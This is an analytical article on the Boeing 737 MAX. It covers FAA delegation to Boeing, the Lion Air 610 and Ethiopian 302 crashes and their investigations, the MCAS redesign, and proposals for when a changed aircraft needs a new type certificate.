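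The House committee accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate. But the committee acknowledged that regulators worldwide rely on delegation and did not call for an end to it. Its proposals for better oversight and a direct line to the FAA are close to the panel's. The two differ mostly in how they explain the FAA's failure. The panel largely blamed poor information and too few experienced staff, while the committee thought senior FAA managers also tended to take Boeing's side.

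Its best evidence is a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable. Fragments from a burst engine can cut through an aircraft's controls, as happened to a DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, killing 112 people. When the FAA considered the cable on the 737 NG in 1997, it accepted the design but warned Boeing that it would review its position if a later version had new engines. In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply on the MAX without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree. An expert panel inside the FAA concluded in January 2017 that the managers' approach did not meet the minimum level of safety, and a review board backed the panel. A senior manager still closed the matter in Boeing's favor, against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials.

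The FAA's own managers made this decision rather than delegating it, and they knew of the objections, so keeping more work inside the agency would not have helped. The rudder cable played no part in either crash, and managers are entitled to overrule specialists, but the committee found that these managers had not answered the objections persuasively.

A dispute over Boeing's 787 followed a similar course. Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing, where it protected the fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision.

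Delegation and deference to Boeing seem to have combined in an earlier case involving the 787. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, a colleague wanted Boeing to enclose the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which approved the batteries without a container. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013 and then required a steel container.

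The inspector general reported in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee ODA units, and that its inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems. These failures look more like a shortage of people and planning than loyalty to Boeing, so regulatory capture does not fully explain the weak oversight. Congress also passed a law in 2012 requiring the FAA to work with industry on improving certification, and one result was a larger ODA program. The committee mentions this but says little about Congress's share of the blame.

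FAA employees were divided over delegation. In a MITRE survey for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service, and 43 percent in the safety organization as a whole, thought that the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited replied, so the results may overrepresent unhappy staff. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that it was naive to expect a company with money at stake always to make the right findings. The unions had an interest in more FAA jobs, but their prediction was a good one.

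Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record is strong evidence that delegation is not reckless in general, but weaker evidence for the ODA program, because most of the aircraft flying in those years were of types that the FAA had approved before the program began.

### Changes after the crashes

After publishing a timeline in 2020, the inspector general concluded in a second report on the MAX, in February 2021, that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

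By then Congress had passed the December 2020 law that set the deadline for modern cockpit alerts. It requires the FAA to approve new members of aircraft manufacturers' units, which partly restores the older system. It also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a representative's work for the FAA. Under the law, the FAA may not delegate findings on a critical system of an airliner until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. On the MAX, this rule would have required the FAA to check the assumption that pilots would react in four seconds, if the FAA had recognized MCAS as critical.

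Congress also ordered an independent review of how these units work, and the expert panel reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against representatives but had not eliminated them, because managers could still influence representatives' pay and the order in which they were furloughed. It also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

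The law has addressed how representatives are appointed more thoroughly than how they are paid. They are still Boeing employees, and it is hard to see how they could keep the inside knowledge that makes them useful if they were not.

### Approving a design and approving each aircraft

All of this concerns the approval of a design. The FAA also has to approve each aircraft built to that design, by issuing an airworthiness certificate at the end of production. A factory mistake can make an aircraft unsafe, but so can a flawed design that is built correctly, and the aircraft in the two crashes had a flawed design.

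Boeing's unit also used to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA took this power away for the MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The 2019 decision was a strong signal of distrust, but it did not address how the FAA had delegated the review of MCAS.

It also did not prevent the Alaska Airlines blowout of January 2024. The panel that came off was a door plug, which fills an unused exit. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow repairs nearby, and Boeing had no record that they had done so. The aircraft was delivered in October 2023, while the FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself. An inspector from either Boeing or the FAA was unlikely to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall in a finished aircraft.

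In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. The FAA (2026) said that the findings on production quality over the following eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

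On 17 July 2026 the FAA told Congress that Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes*, a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review. The change took effect three days later. The trade magazine Airways noted that the decision covers individual aircraft and does not mean Boeing is certifying the MAX or 787 designs again.

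The comparison is useful but limited. Both sides were certifying aircraft from the same factories during a period of close scrutiny, so similar results were likely as long as Boeing's people were competent and honest about what they saw. The comparison could not show how Boeing's people would behave once the FAA was watching less closely. The FAA's argument for moving inspectors to earlier stages of production is more convincing, because an inspector there might have noticed the open door plug.

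Boeing's unit continues its design work under a separate decision. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, four months before it let Boeing issue any airworthiness certificates again.

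## The two crashes and the accident investigations

The Lion Air aircraft had faults for three days before it crashed. On 26 October 2018, on a flight from Tianjin, China, to Manado, Indonesia, fault flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display. The fault returned, and on 28 October mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, installed a left angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers both that evening's flight to Jakarta and the fatal flight the next morning.

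On both flights, MCAS could activate only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (the wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing) were fully retracted. It could drive the stabilizer nose-down for nine or ten seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again about five seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to flip two "cutout" switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and then trim by hand.

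### The flight from Denpasar to Jakarta

The stick shaker started just after liftoff and ran for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain compared the two pilots' displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own was wrong and had the first officer fly. An off-duty MAX first officer in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer at the controls found the column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided he had a runaway stabilizer and turned off the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned it back on, the nose-down trim resumed almost at once, and he turned it off again.

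This crew saved the aircraft without having heard of MCAS, but their success is limited support for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the failure. They had a third pilot watching, and the captain knew that mechanics had just replaced the left sensor. KNKT thought this knowledge might explain why he handed over control so readily.

The captain then flew on to Jakarta, reasoning that none of the three checklists he had completed told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights with a stick shaker activation between 2001 and 2018, and only five of them, including this one, continued to their destination.

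In the aircraft's log he reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He also filed an electronic safety report that described the speed trim system as "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-data lines on the left side, ran a test and released the aircraft. He skipped a required leak test, but KNKT noted that neither of the relevant procedures included a check of the angle-of-attack value, so following them exactly would not have revealed the sensor's fault. A fuller log entry would have given him a better chance of finding it. *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Lion Air should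 have grounded the jet after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

### Lion Air flight 610

Flight 610 took off at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October. The captain, aged 31, had about 6,000 flying hours and the first officer, aged 41, about 5,200. Before departure, the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's problems.

The captain's stick shaker began as the nose wheel left the runway. Within ten seconds the first officer reported that the two airspeed readings disagreed, and half a minute later he reported that the altitude readings did too. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. When the controller asked what was wrong, he said they had a "flight control problem".

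MCAS first moved the stabilizer at 6:22:33, about two minutes after takeoff, when the flaps had fully retracted. It ran for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again and trimmed the nose up, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet. With the flaps out, the automatic trim soon shortened to bursts of one or two seconds, and the aircraft climbed to around 5,000 feet. At 6:24:52, the flaps began to retract again. The recorder captured no conversation about the retraction, and it is unclear whether either pilot had linked the trouble to the flaps.

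The captain asked for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist at 6:24:05, and the first officer found the page 72 seconds later. The checklist was a reasonable choice given the alerts, but it covered wrong speed readings, not a moving stabilizer.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time the crew trimmed the nose back up, and the captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. At 6:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over, and KNKT's timeline records no explanation of what he had been doing with the trim. Six seconds after the request, the first officer said "I have control", and the recording ended 60 seconds later.

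In the table, a lower stabilizer figure means more nose-down trim. The captain had generally been keeping it between 5 and 6 units.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest stabilizer position given | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
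| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 59 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given | Not given |

The first officer was pressing the correct switch, but too briefly. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitudes, replied that it was OK. Seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. A diver died during the recovery work in the Java Sea.

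### The emergency directive

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued emergency airworthiness directive 2018-23-51, a legally binding order to airlines. The agency warned that a falsely high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim commands and possibly "impact with terrain". Airlines had three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. Pilots were to follow the existing runaway stabilizer drill, use the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, and leave it off for the rest of the flight. In a note, the FAA added that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the load on the control column before they cut the power.

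The directive described what MCAS would do, but neither it nor Boeing's bulletin of the day before named the system. Many pilots first learned of it from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November. The lack of explanation mattered more than the missing name, because a pilot who knew the system worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off could have kept the flaps extended after a false stall warning, or extended them again.

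### The forecast of 15 crashes

The FAA then estimated how many fatal crashes would occur if Boeing never fixed MCAS. Its worksheet, dated 3 December 2018, became public at a House hearing a year later. The agency assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of 45 years, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. It estimated 15.4 fatal crashes over that time, or about one every three years.

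The arithmetic can be run backward to find how often the FAA must have expected the failure itself:

- 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years make 216,000 aircraft-years.
- If one crew in 100 crashes, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 false activations.
- That is one activation for every 140 aircraft-years, and one crash for every 14,000.

At 3,000 flight hours a year, which is typical for a short-haul jet, this comes to one crash every 42 million hours. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours, so even on the optimistic assumption about crews, MCAS missed the standard by a factor of more than 20.

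The MAX kept flying because the FAA treated the directive as a stopgap while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to take months. The risk over that period looked small. At the worksheet's rate, a fleet of 400 aircraft, slightly more than were in service, had about a 3 percent chance of a crash in a year. Regulators sometimes let aircraft fly for a limited time with a known fault, and a large risk over 45 years does not by itself require a grounding.

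But the result depended heavily on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. By December 2018 two crews were known to have faced a false activation, and one had crashed. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the directive should have improved the odds. Still, the same arithmetic gives nearly three activations a year among 400 aircraft, so if half of all crews failed, there would be more than one crash a year. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report lists the episode in its contents as "Gambling with the Public's Safety". That is harsh about the method, but it fairly describes the assumption about pilots, which had little evidence behind it. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, conceded at the hearing that the result had not been satisfactory.

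### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boeing delivered the aircraft involved in the second crash to Ethiopian Airlines on 15 November 2018, with the directive's text already in its flight manual. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes the accident almost second by second. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

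Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 8:38 a.m. on 10 March 2019, with both angle-of-attack sensors reading normally. Seconds after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one's never went above about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's.

The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. The autopilot was using the same false data and lowered the nose to gain speed the plane did not need. The captain called for the flaps to come up. At 8:39:56, after about half a minute, the autopilot disconnected itself. Four seconds later the flaps were fully retracted, and both of MCAS's conditions were met.

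| Activation | Start | Length | Stabilizer | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8:40:00 | 9 seconds | From 4.6 to 2.1 units | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| Second | 8:40:22 | About 7 seconds | Nose-down again | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3; crew uses the cutout switches at about 8:40:38 |
| Third | 8:40:43 | Not given | No movement, because the motor has no power | Both pilots pull on the column |
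| Fourth | 8:43:21 | About 5 seconds | From 2.3 to 1.0 | Crew pulls but cannot stop the dive |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. His diagnosis was correct, but the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, about half its setting before MCAS started, and the motor could no longer move it. For the next two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The captain repeatedly asked the first officer to pull with him. When the first officer tried the hand-turned trim, he reported within seconds that it was not working.

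The engines had stayed at about 94 percent, close to takeoff power. At 8:41:21 the aircraft passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and the overspeed clacker sounded while the stick shaker was still active. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but neither reduced thrust. As the aircraft flew faster, the air pressed harder on the tail, which made the trim wheel harder to turn.

Shortly after 8:43 the crew restored power to the motor, against the directive's instruction. Nothing else had moved the stabilizer, so their decision was understandable. They made only two brief nose-up inputs, and MCAS activated five seconds after the second. The recording ended 23 seconds later, with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose-down at about 500 knots.

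### How the crews' responses compared with Boeing's assumptions

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to unwanted trim in about four seconds and, if it continued, use a memorized procedure. It had tested this assumption in a simulator in 2012. KNKT found that the tests moved the stabilizer directly and did not reproduce the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments.

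Both accident captains took longer than four seconds to counter MCAS the first time it activated. The captain of flight 610 began trimming nose-up about 11 seconds after MCAS started, and the captain of flight 302 about 14 seconds after. By then the captain of flight 302 was already pulling hard on the control column, so he had noticed that something was wrong, but he had not yet corrected the trim.

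In the 21 activations between 6:25 and 6:31, MCAS ran for an average of about four and a half seconds before the Lion Air crew countered it. That is close to the reaction time Boeing had assumed, and the crew's corrections kept the aircraft in the air for five minutes. Boeing had also expected pilots to identify a runaway stabilizer, but neither of these pilots did. Boeing told the investigators that pilots would recognize *continuous* nose-down trim as a runaway, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and came back after a pause.

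For two and a half minutes, the Ethiopian crew also pulled with an average force a quarter above the FAA's 75-pound limit for a short two-handed pull. That limit applies to the handling tests in section 25.143 and does not cover every failure.

### Indonesia's nine factors

KNKT published its final report on 25 October 2019. It names no single cause and lists nine contributing factors:

1. Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses followed industry guidelines but proved wrong.
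2. Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts that would accompany a failure, led Boeing and the FAA to accept a design with one sensor.
3. Relying on one sensor left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
4. The manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS.
5. The AOA Disagree message did not work, so it could not point the crew or the mechanics to the sensor.
6. A repair shop in Florida, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and not noticed.
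7. The installation test in Denpasar did not catch the error, and investigators could not establish that the mechanics had done it properly.
8. The previous crew's log entry omitted the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer procedure.
9. The accident crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls, partly because of weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication that had shown up in their training.

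The committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told Antara, the Indonesian news agency, that preventing any one of the nine factors might have prevented the crash. This probably overstates the importance of some factors, since better radio discipline would have helped less than a second sensor. Press coverage tended to pick out one factor. For example, the Los Angeles Times (2019), carrying an Associated Press story, reported that the aircraft crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction.

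The list puts design first but also includes the crew's performance. The training records support this ninth factor. In 2013 an assessor noted the first officer's tendency to fixate, and later assessors recorded that he had difficulty flying manually. The remarks in the captain's records mostly concerned teamwork. Both men had nevertheless passed their recent checks, so the certification assumptions should have covered pilots like them.

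### Ethiopia's report and the dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's final report, dated 23 December 2022, reached a narrower conclusion. As quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, it attributed the crash to "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" caused by the false sensor reading. The report called the activation unrecoverable. Its contributing factors concern the aircraft's design, certification and documentation, not the pilots.

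Under international rules, countries that take part in an investigation can have their comments attached to the final report. The NTSB sent comments on the draft, but Ethiopia left them out. The NTSB then took "the unusual step" of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). Key.Aero reported the NTSB's complaint that Ethiopia had only linked to an outdated version of the comments.

The board agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but rejected the word "unrecoverable". It argued that the crew could have saved the aircraft with the procedures available at the time, by reducing thrust and holding the electric trim switch until the load was gone. It also thought the airline had not prepared its pilots properly after the November directive. In a second set of comments, NTSB (2023) disputed several of the report's findings.

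France's investigation agency, the BEA, had read out the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request. BEA's *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023) agreed with the Americans about the crew's role and emphasized the period before MCAS first acted. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies said that the Ethiopian report had ignored or suppressed recorder data. John Lauber, a former US board member and later an Airbus safety executive, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

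The Ethiopian report's own timeline confirms most of the factual criticisms. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot with the stick shaker running, neither pilot reduced thrust, and the crew cut power to the motor while the stabilizer was badly out of position. The report spends only about two pages on crew coordination, which is thin for a flight on which the first officer did not answer the captain's first request to contact the controllers.

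Ethiopian officials had defended the crew from the start. In April 2019 the transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, said that the pilots had repeatedly performed all the manufacturer's procedures. That was an overstatement, since the procedure was to leave the cutout switches alone once set. A better defence is that the advice to relieve the load before cutting the power was in a note, not in the drill's main steps, so a crew that followed only those steps could end up in the same situation. The captain's stick shaker was also warning of a stall, which is a strong reason not to reduce thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, tried the failure in a simulator and told Congress in June 2019 that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews would run out of time and altitude.

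The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The American and French agencies thought a bird had probably struck it. The Ethiopian bureau pointed to electrical and flight control faults that had begun 18 days after delivery, and wrote that a bird strike could explain none of them. That is true, but a bird could still have hit the sensor on 10 March. The sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second after a normal takeoff roll, which fits a sudden impact better than a slowly developing fault. The bureau's argument also fits poorly with the minister's statement, reported by the state news agency ENA (2022), that nothing was wrong before takeoff.

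Both governments had a stake in the findings. Ethiopia owns the airline, and the US board represented the country that had designed and approved the aircraft. The French investigators are harder to dismiss on those grounds, and the US board had already criticized Boeing's testing in 2019. The French and US view of the crew is probably accurate, but it is less convincing as a defence of the aircraft, because MCAS was certified on the assumption that ordinary crews would not make such mistakes.

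### The grounding and the corrected MCAS

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the plane on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that showed a flight path similar to Lion Air's. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, by Flightradar24's count. The FAA lifted its own order on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines completed the new pilot training and installed new flight control software. It also required a working AOA Disagree message, revised emergency checklists, and changes to the stabilizer's wiring.

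| | Original MCAS | MCAS from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | One sensor | Both sensors; MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One for each high-angle event |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than pilots can overcome by pulling on the column |

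The sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS from acting on either accident flight, since the readings differed by 21 degrees on one and by as much as 59 on the other. The other two changes cover cases the comparison would miss, such as both sensors being wrong in the same way. The two flight control computers also now check each other's commands and can stop a faulty command from moving the stabilizer.

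With the new software, a crew with the same sensor failure would still have a false stick shaker and disagreeing airspeed readings shortly after takeoff, but the stabilizer would stay where they had set it.

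## Whether a new certificate would have helped, and how the rule is being rewritten

After the crashes, many critics argued that the FAA should have made Boeing apply for a new type certificate. If that process would have exposed the faults in MCAS, regulators should make derivatives harder to approve. Otherwise, a stricter rule would cost manufacturers a lot without fixing the main weakness.

### The dispute over derivative status

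The House committee's staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the certification system was flawed. This is a fair argument for reform, but it would apply equally to an all-new aircraft that met every current rule and crashed twice. To blame the amended certificate, a critic also has to show that the older rules the MAX inherited, or the narrower review that came with them, let through a fault that a full review would have stopped.

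A Special Committee advising the Transportation Department concluded that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have produced more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had set up the committee in 2019 to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Its chairs were Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, and Lee Moak, a former president of the largest US pilots' union. In its *Official Report* of January 2020, the committee found the certification system effective overall but called for some changes, including clearer guidance on how a modification to one system affects others, and formal safety management programs at manufacturers.

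The department chose the Special Committee's members, and the report was favorable to the department's own agency, so there is some reason for suspicion. The conclusion about scrutiny is also too broad. A new certificate would have required Boeing to show that the whole aircraft met 2012 rules, including the parts carried over from the NG, and that is more scrutiny in the ordinary sense of the word. The committee's conclusion is better supported for MCAS, which was new and had to meet current rules either way.

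### The 787 and other derivatives

Boeing's 787 is a useful comparison because the FAA approved it with a new type certificate in August 2011, a few years before the MAX. The FAA had no adequate rule for the aircraft's large lithium-ion batteries, so it had written special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated in its safety assessment that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

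In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a smoking battery forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the 787. With two failures in fewer than 100,000 flight hours worldwide, the batteries were failing at least 200 times as often as Boeing had predicted. The NTSB's 2014 report on the Boston fire blamed a short circuit inside one battery cell, which had spread to the others. Boeing had not designed the battery to contain the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA had not noticed.

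As with MCAS, Boeing introduced a new system on the 787 and made an optimistic assumption about how a failure would unfold, and the FAA accepted that assumption. The 787's new certificate did not prevent this, even though the FAA had identified the batteries as novel and written special requirements for them. A full review can therefore miss this kind of error, although one case can't show that new certificates never help.

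Other manufacturers also certify new aircraft as versions of older ones. European regulators approved the A320neo in 2015 as a version of the A320, which dates from 1988. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) cites the Cessna 560XL, a business jet whose weight and thrust are up to 87 percent above those of the first model on its certificate. If amended certificates were dangerous in themselves, we would expect many more accidents like the MAX's.

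But the Airbus comparison is of limited help to Boeing, because the A320 had electronic flight controls and a central screen for written alerts from the beginning. The A320neo therefore inherited a fairly modern cockpit, unlike the MAX. A critic can accept that most derivatives are safe and still object to one that inherits 50-year-old design decisions.

### Faults that a new certificate would have exposed

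Only some of the MAX's faults depended on the choice of certificate. The table assumes that Boeing had instead applied for a new certificate for the same aircraft.

| Fault | Would a new certificate have helped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old cockpit alerts | Yes | Boeing would have had to meet the 2010 rule in full or ask for an exemption, with public notice and comment |
| Angle-of-attack sensor keeping its old approval | Probably | Boeing would have had to prove the sensing system again, on an aircraft that had MCAS |
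| MCAS relying on one sensor | Possibly | MCAS already had to meet current rules, but a review of the sensor might have raised the question |
| Assumption that pilots would react in about four seconds | No | Manufacturers could make the same assumption for new aircraft |
| FAA offices not knowing about the 2016 redesign | No | The failure was in communication |
| Pilots not knowing about MCAS | Uncertain | The FAA decides type ratings and training separately from the certificate |
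| Missing AOA Disagree message | No | Boeing knew that its software did not match the approved design and delayed the repair |

A new type certificate does not always require a new pilot qualification. Boeing's 757 and 767 have separate type certificates, but the FAA gave them a common type rating. Boeing could have sought a common rating for a newly certificated MAX and earlier 737s, although the new alerts might have required more than Level B training.

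By this account, a new certificate would have improved the chance of catching the problem, but the problem would probably still have been missed. The most harmful mistake was the assumption about pilots, which would have been accepted with or without a new certificate.

But the table leaves out a larger effect, which is that Boeing might not have submitted the same aircraft if the FAA had insisted on a new certificate. Bringing the 737's older structure and cockpit up to 2012 rules would have removed much of the cost advantage of re-engining it, and Boeing's managers had initially preferred an all-new jet. A new jet could have had longer landing gear and room for larger engines under the wing, perhaps with no need for MCAS. The derivative route may therefore have affected what Boeing built more than how the FAA checked it. This is speculative, and a new jet would have had new systems that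 could also have failed.

### What Congress asked for in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Section 117 told the FAA to improve its policy on amended certificates, to re-examine the assumptions behind it, and to make sure that it judged changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), Congress also wanted the agency to consider two specific restrictions:

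- a fixed time after which nobody could amend a type certificate
- a list of design features, such as a new or revised flight control system, that would rule out an amended certificate

Either restriction could have stopped the MAX from joining the 1967 certificate. An age limit of, say, 30 years would have closed that certificate in 1997. The second restriction might have applied too, depending on how the FAA worded it, because MCAS was a new flight control function. But Congress only asked the FAA to consider them.

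Section 105 of the Act addresses MCAS more directly. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots, and about how that system can fail. They must also report later design changes, and the pilots' manuals must describe the system and what to do if it malfunctions. If these requirements had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to report its redesign of MCAS to the FAA and could not have removed MCAS from the manual, whereas a new type certificate would not have guaranteed either.

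As the Special Committee had recommended, the Act also required aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal programs for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA issued the rule requiring them in April 2024. Other sections changed the oversight of the Boeing employees who act for the FAA and barred future designs without modern cockpit alerts. Congress left the central question of when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate to the FAA and foreign regulators.

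### The international group's recommendations

The FAA formed a working group with the regulators of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. Airliners are sold worldwide, so without agreement among regulators a manufacturer could face several different tests for the same change. The group adopted a charter in June 2021 and reported in September 2022.

The group rejected a fixed time limit on certificates. MITRE, the non-profit that had criticized the MAX's alerting exception, had already studied the idea for the FAA and advised against it after comparing the costs and benefits. MITRE also opposed a proposal to abolish exceptions and make manufacturers seek a formal exemption, or a finding of equivalent safety, whenever they wanted to use an older rule. It suggested that the FAA identify the standards most critical to safety and allow less negotiation over those. The group reached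 similar conclusions.

A time limit would have been easy to apply, but age is a poor measure of how much an aircraft has changed, and a manufacturer could respond by rushing through a derivative just before the deadline. The group proposed something closer to a time limit for individual rules. Whenever a regulator tightened a design standard, it would decide whether to set a date after which manufacturers could no longer claim an exception from the new version. This would have been useful for cockpit alerts, where the FAA had no date by which the 737 had to meet the newer standard.

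The group recommended objective criteria for deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate, and a fixed point of comparison, which it called the *reference type design*. Applicants had often compared a proposed aircraft with its immediate predecessor, but the group wanted them to compare it with the design that the regulator had originally certified. A later version could become the reference only if the whole aircraft met every rule in force on the date of application, with no exceptions.

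How much the 737 MAX 8 differs from earlier 737s depends on the model chosen for comparison. Its maximum takeoff weight is less than 5 percent higher than the 737-800's but about two-thirds higher than the 737-100's.

The regulators disagreed about the "impractical" exception, which Boeing had used for its cockpit alerts. Most wanted to abolish it. A few objected that their legal systems limited their power to grant exemptions instead. Two proposed merging it with the exception for rules that would bring no material gain in safety, and judging effort instead of labor and dollar costs. The FAA document recommended seeking public comment on both options. The group also recommended that each regulator set up an advisory board to make decisions more consistent, a step that required no change to the rule.

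### A five-part test for substantial changes

On 15 April 2024 the FAA chartered an advisory committee to turn these ideas into detailed proposals. Its 25 voting members all came from manufacturers, suppliers and industry associations. FAA and foreign officials supported the work but did not vote, and no airline pilots' union or passenger group had a seat.

The committee first considered a single threshold, such as a percentage increase in weight or thrust, but argued that the number would be arbitrary. Airbus had increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle aircraft by about 30 percent while changing little beyond the fuselage length, and Cessna had gone much further on the 560XL. Neither had needed a substantially complete new investigation.

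It proposed five criteria instead. A change to a large aircraft would count as substantial, and require a new certificate, if it met at least three:

1. A different main configuration or type of construction, such as moving the engines from the tail to the wing or replacing a metal airframe with a composite one.
2. A large change to the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40 percent longer, or a wing or tail surface more than 30 percent larger.
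3. Accumulated changes to critical systems that extensively alter the aircraft's overall system architecture or how the crew interacts with it.
4. Engines that work on a different principle.
5. An increase of more than 45 percent in thrust or maximum takeoff weight.

The FAA committee tried the test on past projects and published the results without naming most of the aircraft. Three consecutive entries in its table of non-substantial changes closely match the 737-300, the 737-700 and the MAX 8, each compared with the 737-100. The third shows 66 percent more weight and 109 percent more thrust. The MAX 8 differs from the 737-100 by the same percentages, with a maximum takeoff weight of 182,200 pounds against 110,000 and about 29,300 pounds of thrust per engine against 14,000. The identification is an inference, but it is hard to think of another aircraft that fits.

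| Increase over the original | Probably the 737-300 | Probably the 737-700 | Probably the MAX 8 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuselage length | 17% | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| Wing area | 9% | 37% | 40% | 30% |
| Horizontal tail area | 9% | 13% | 13% | 30% |
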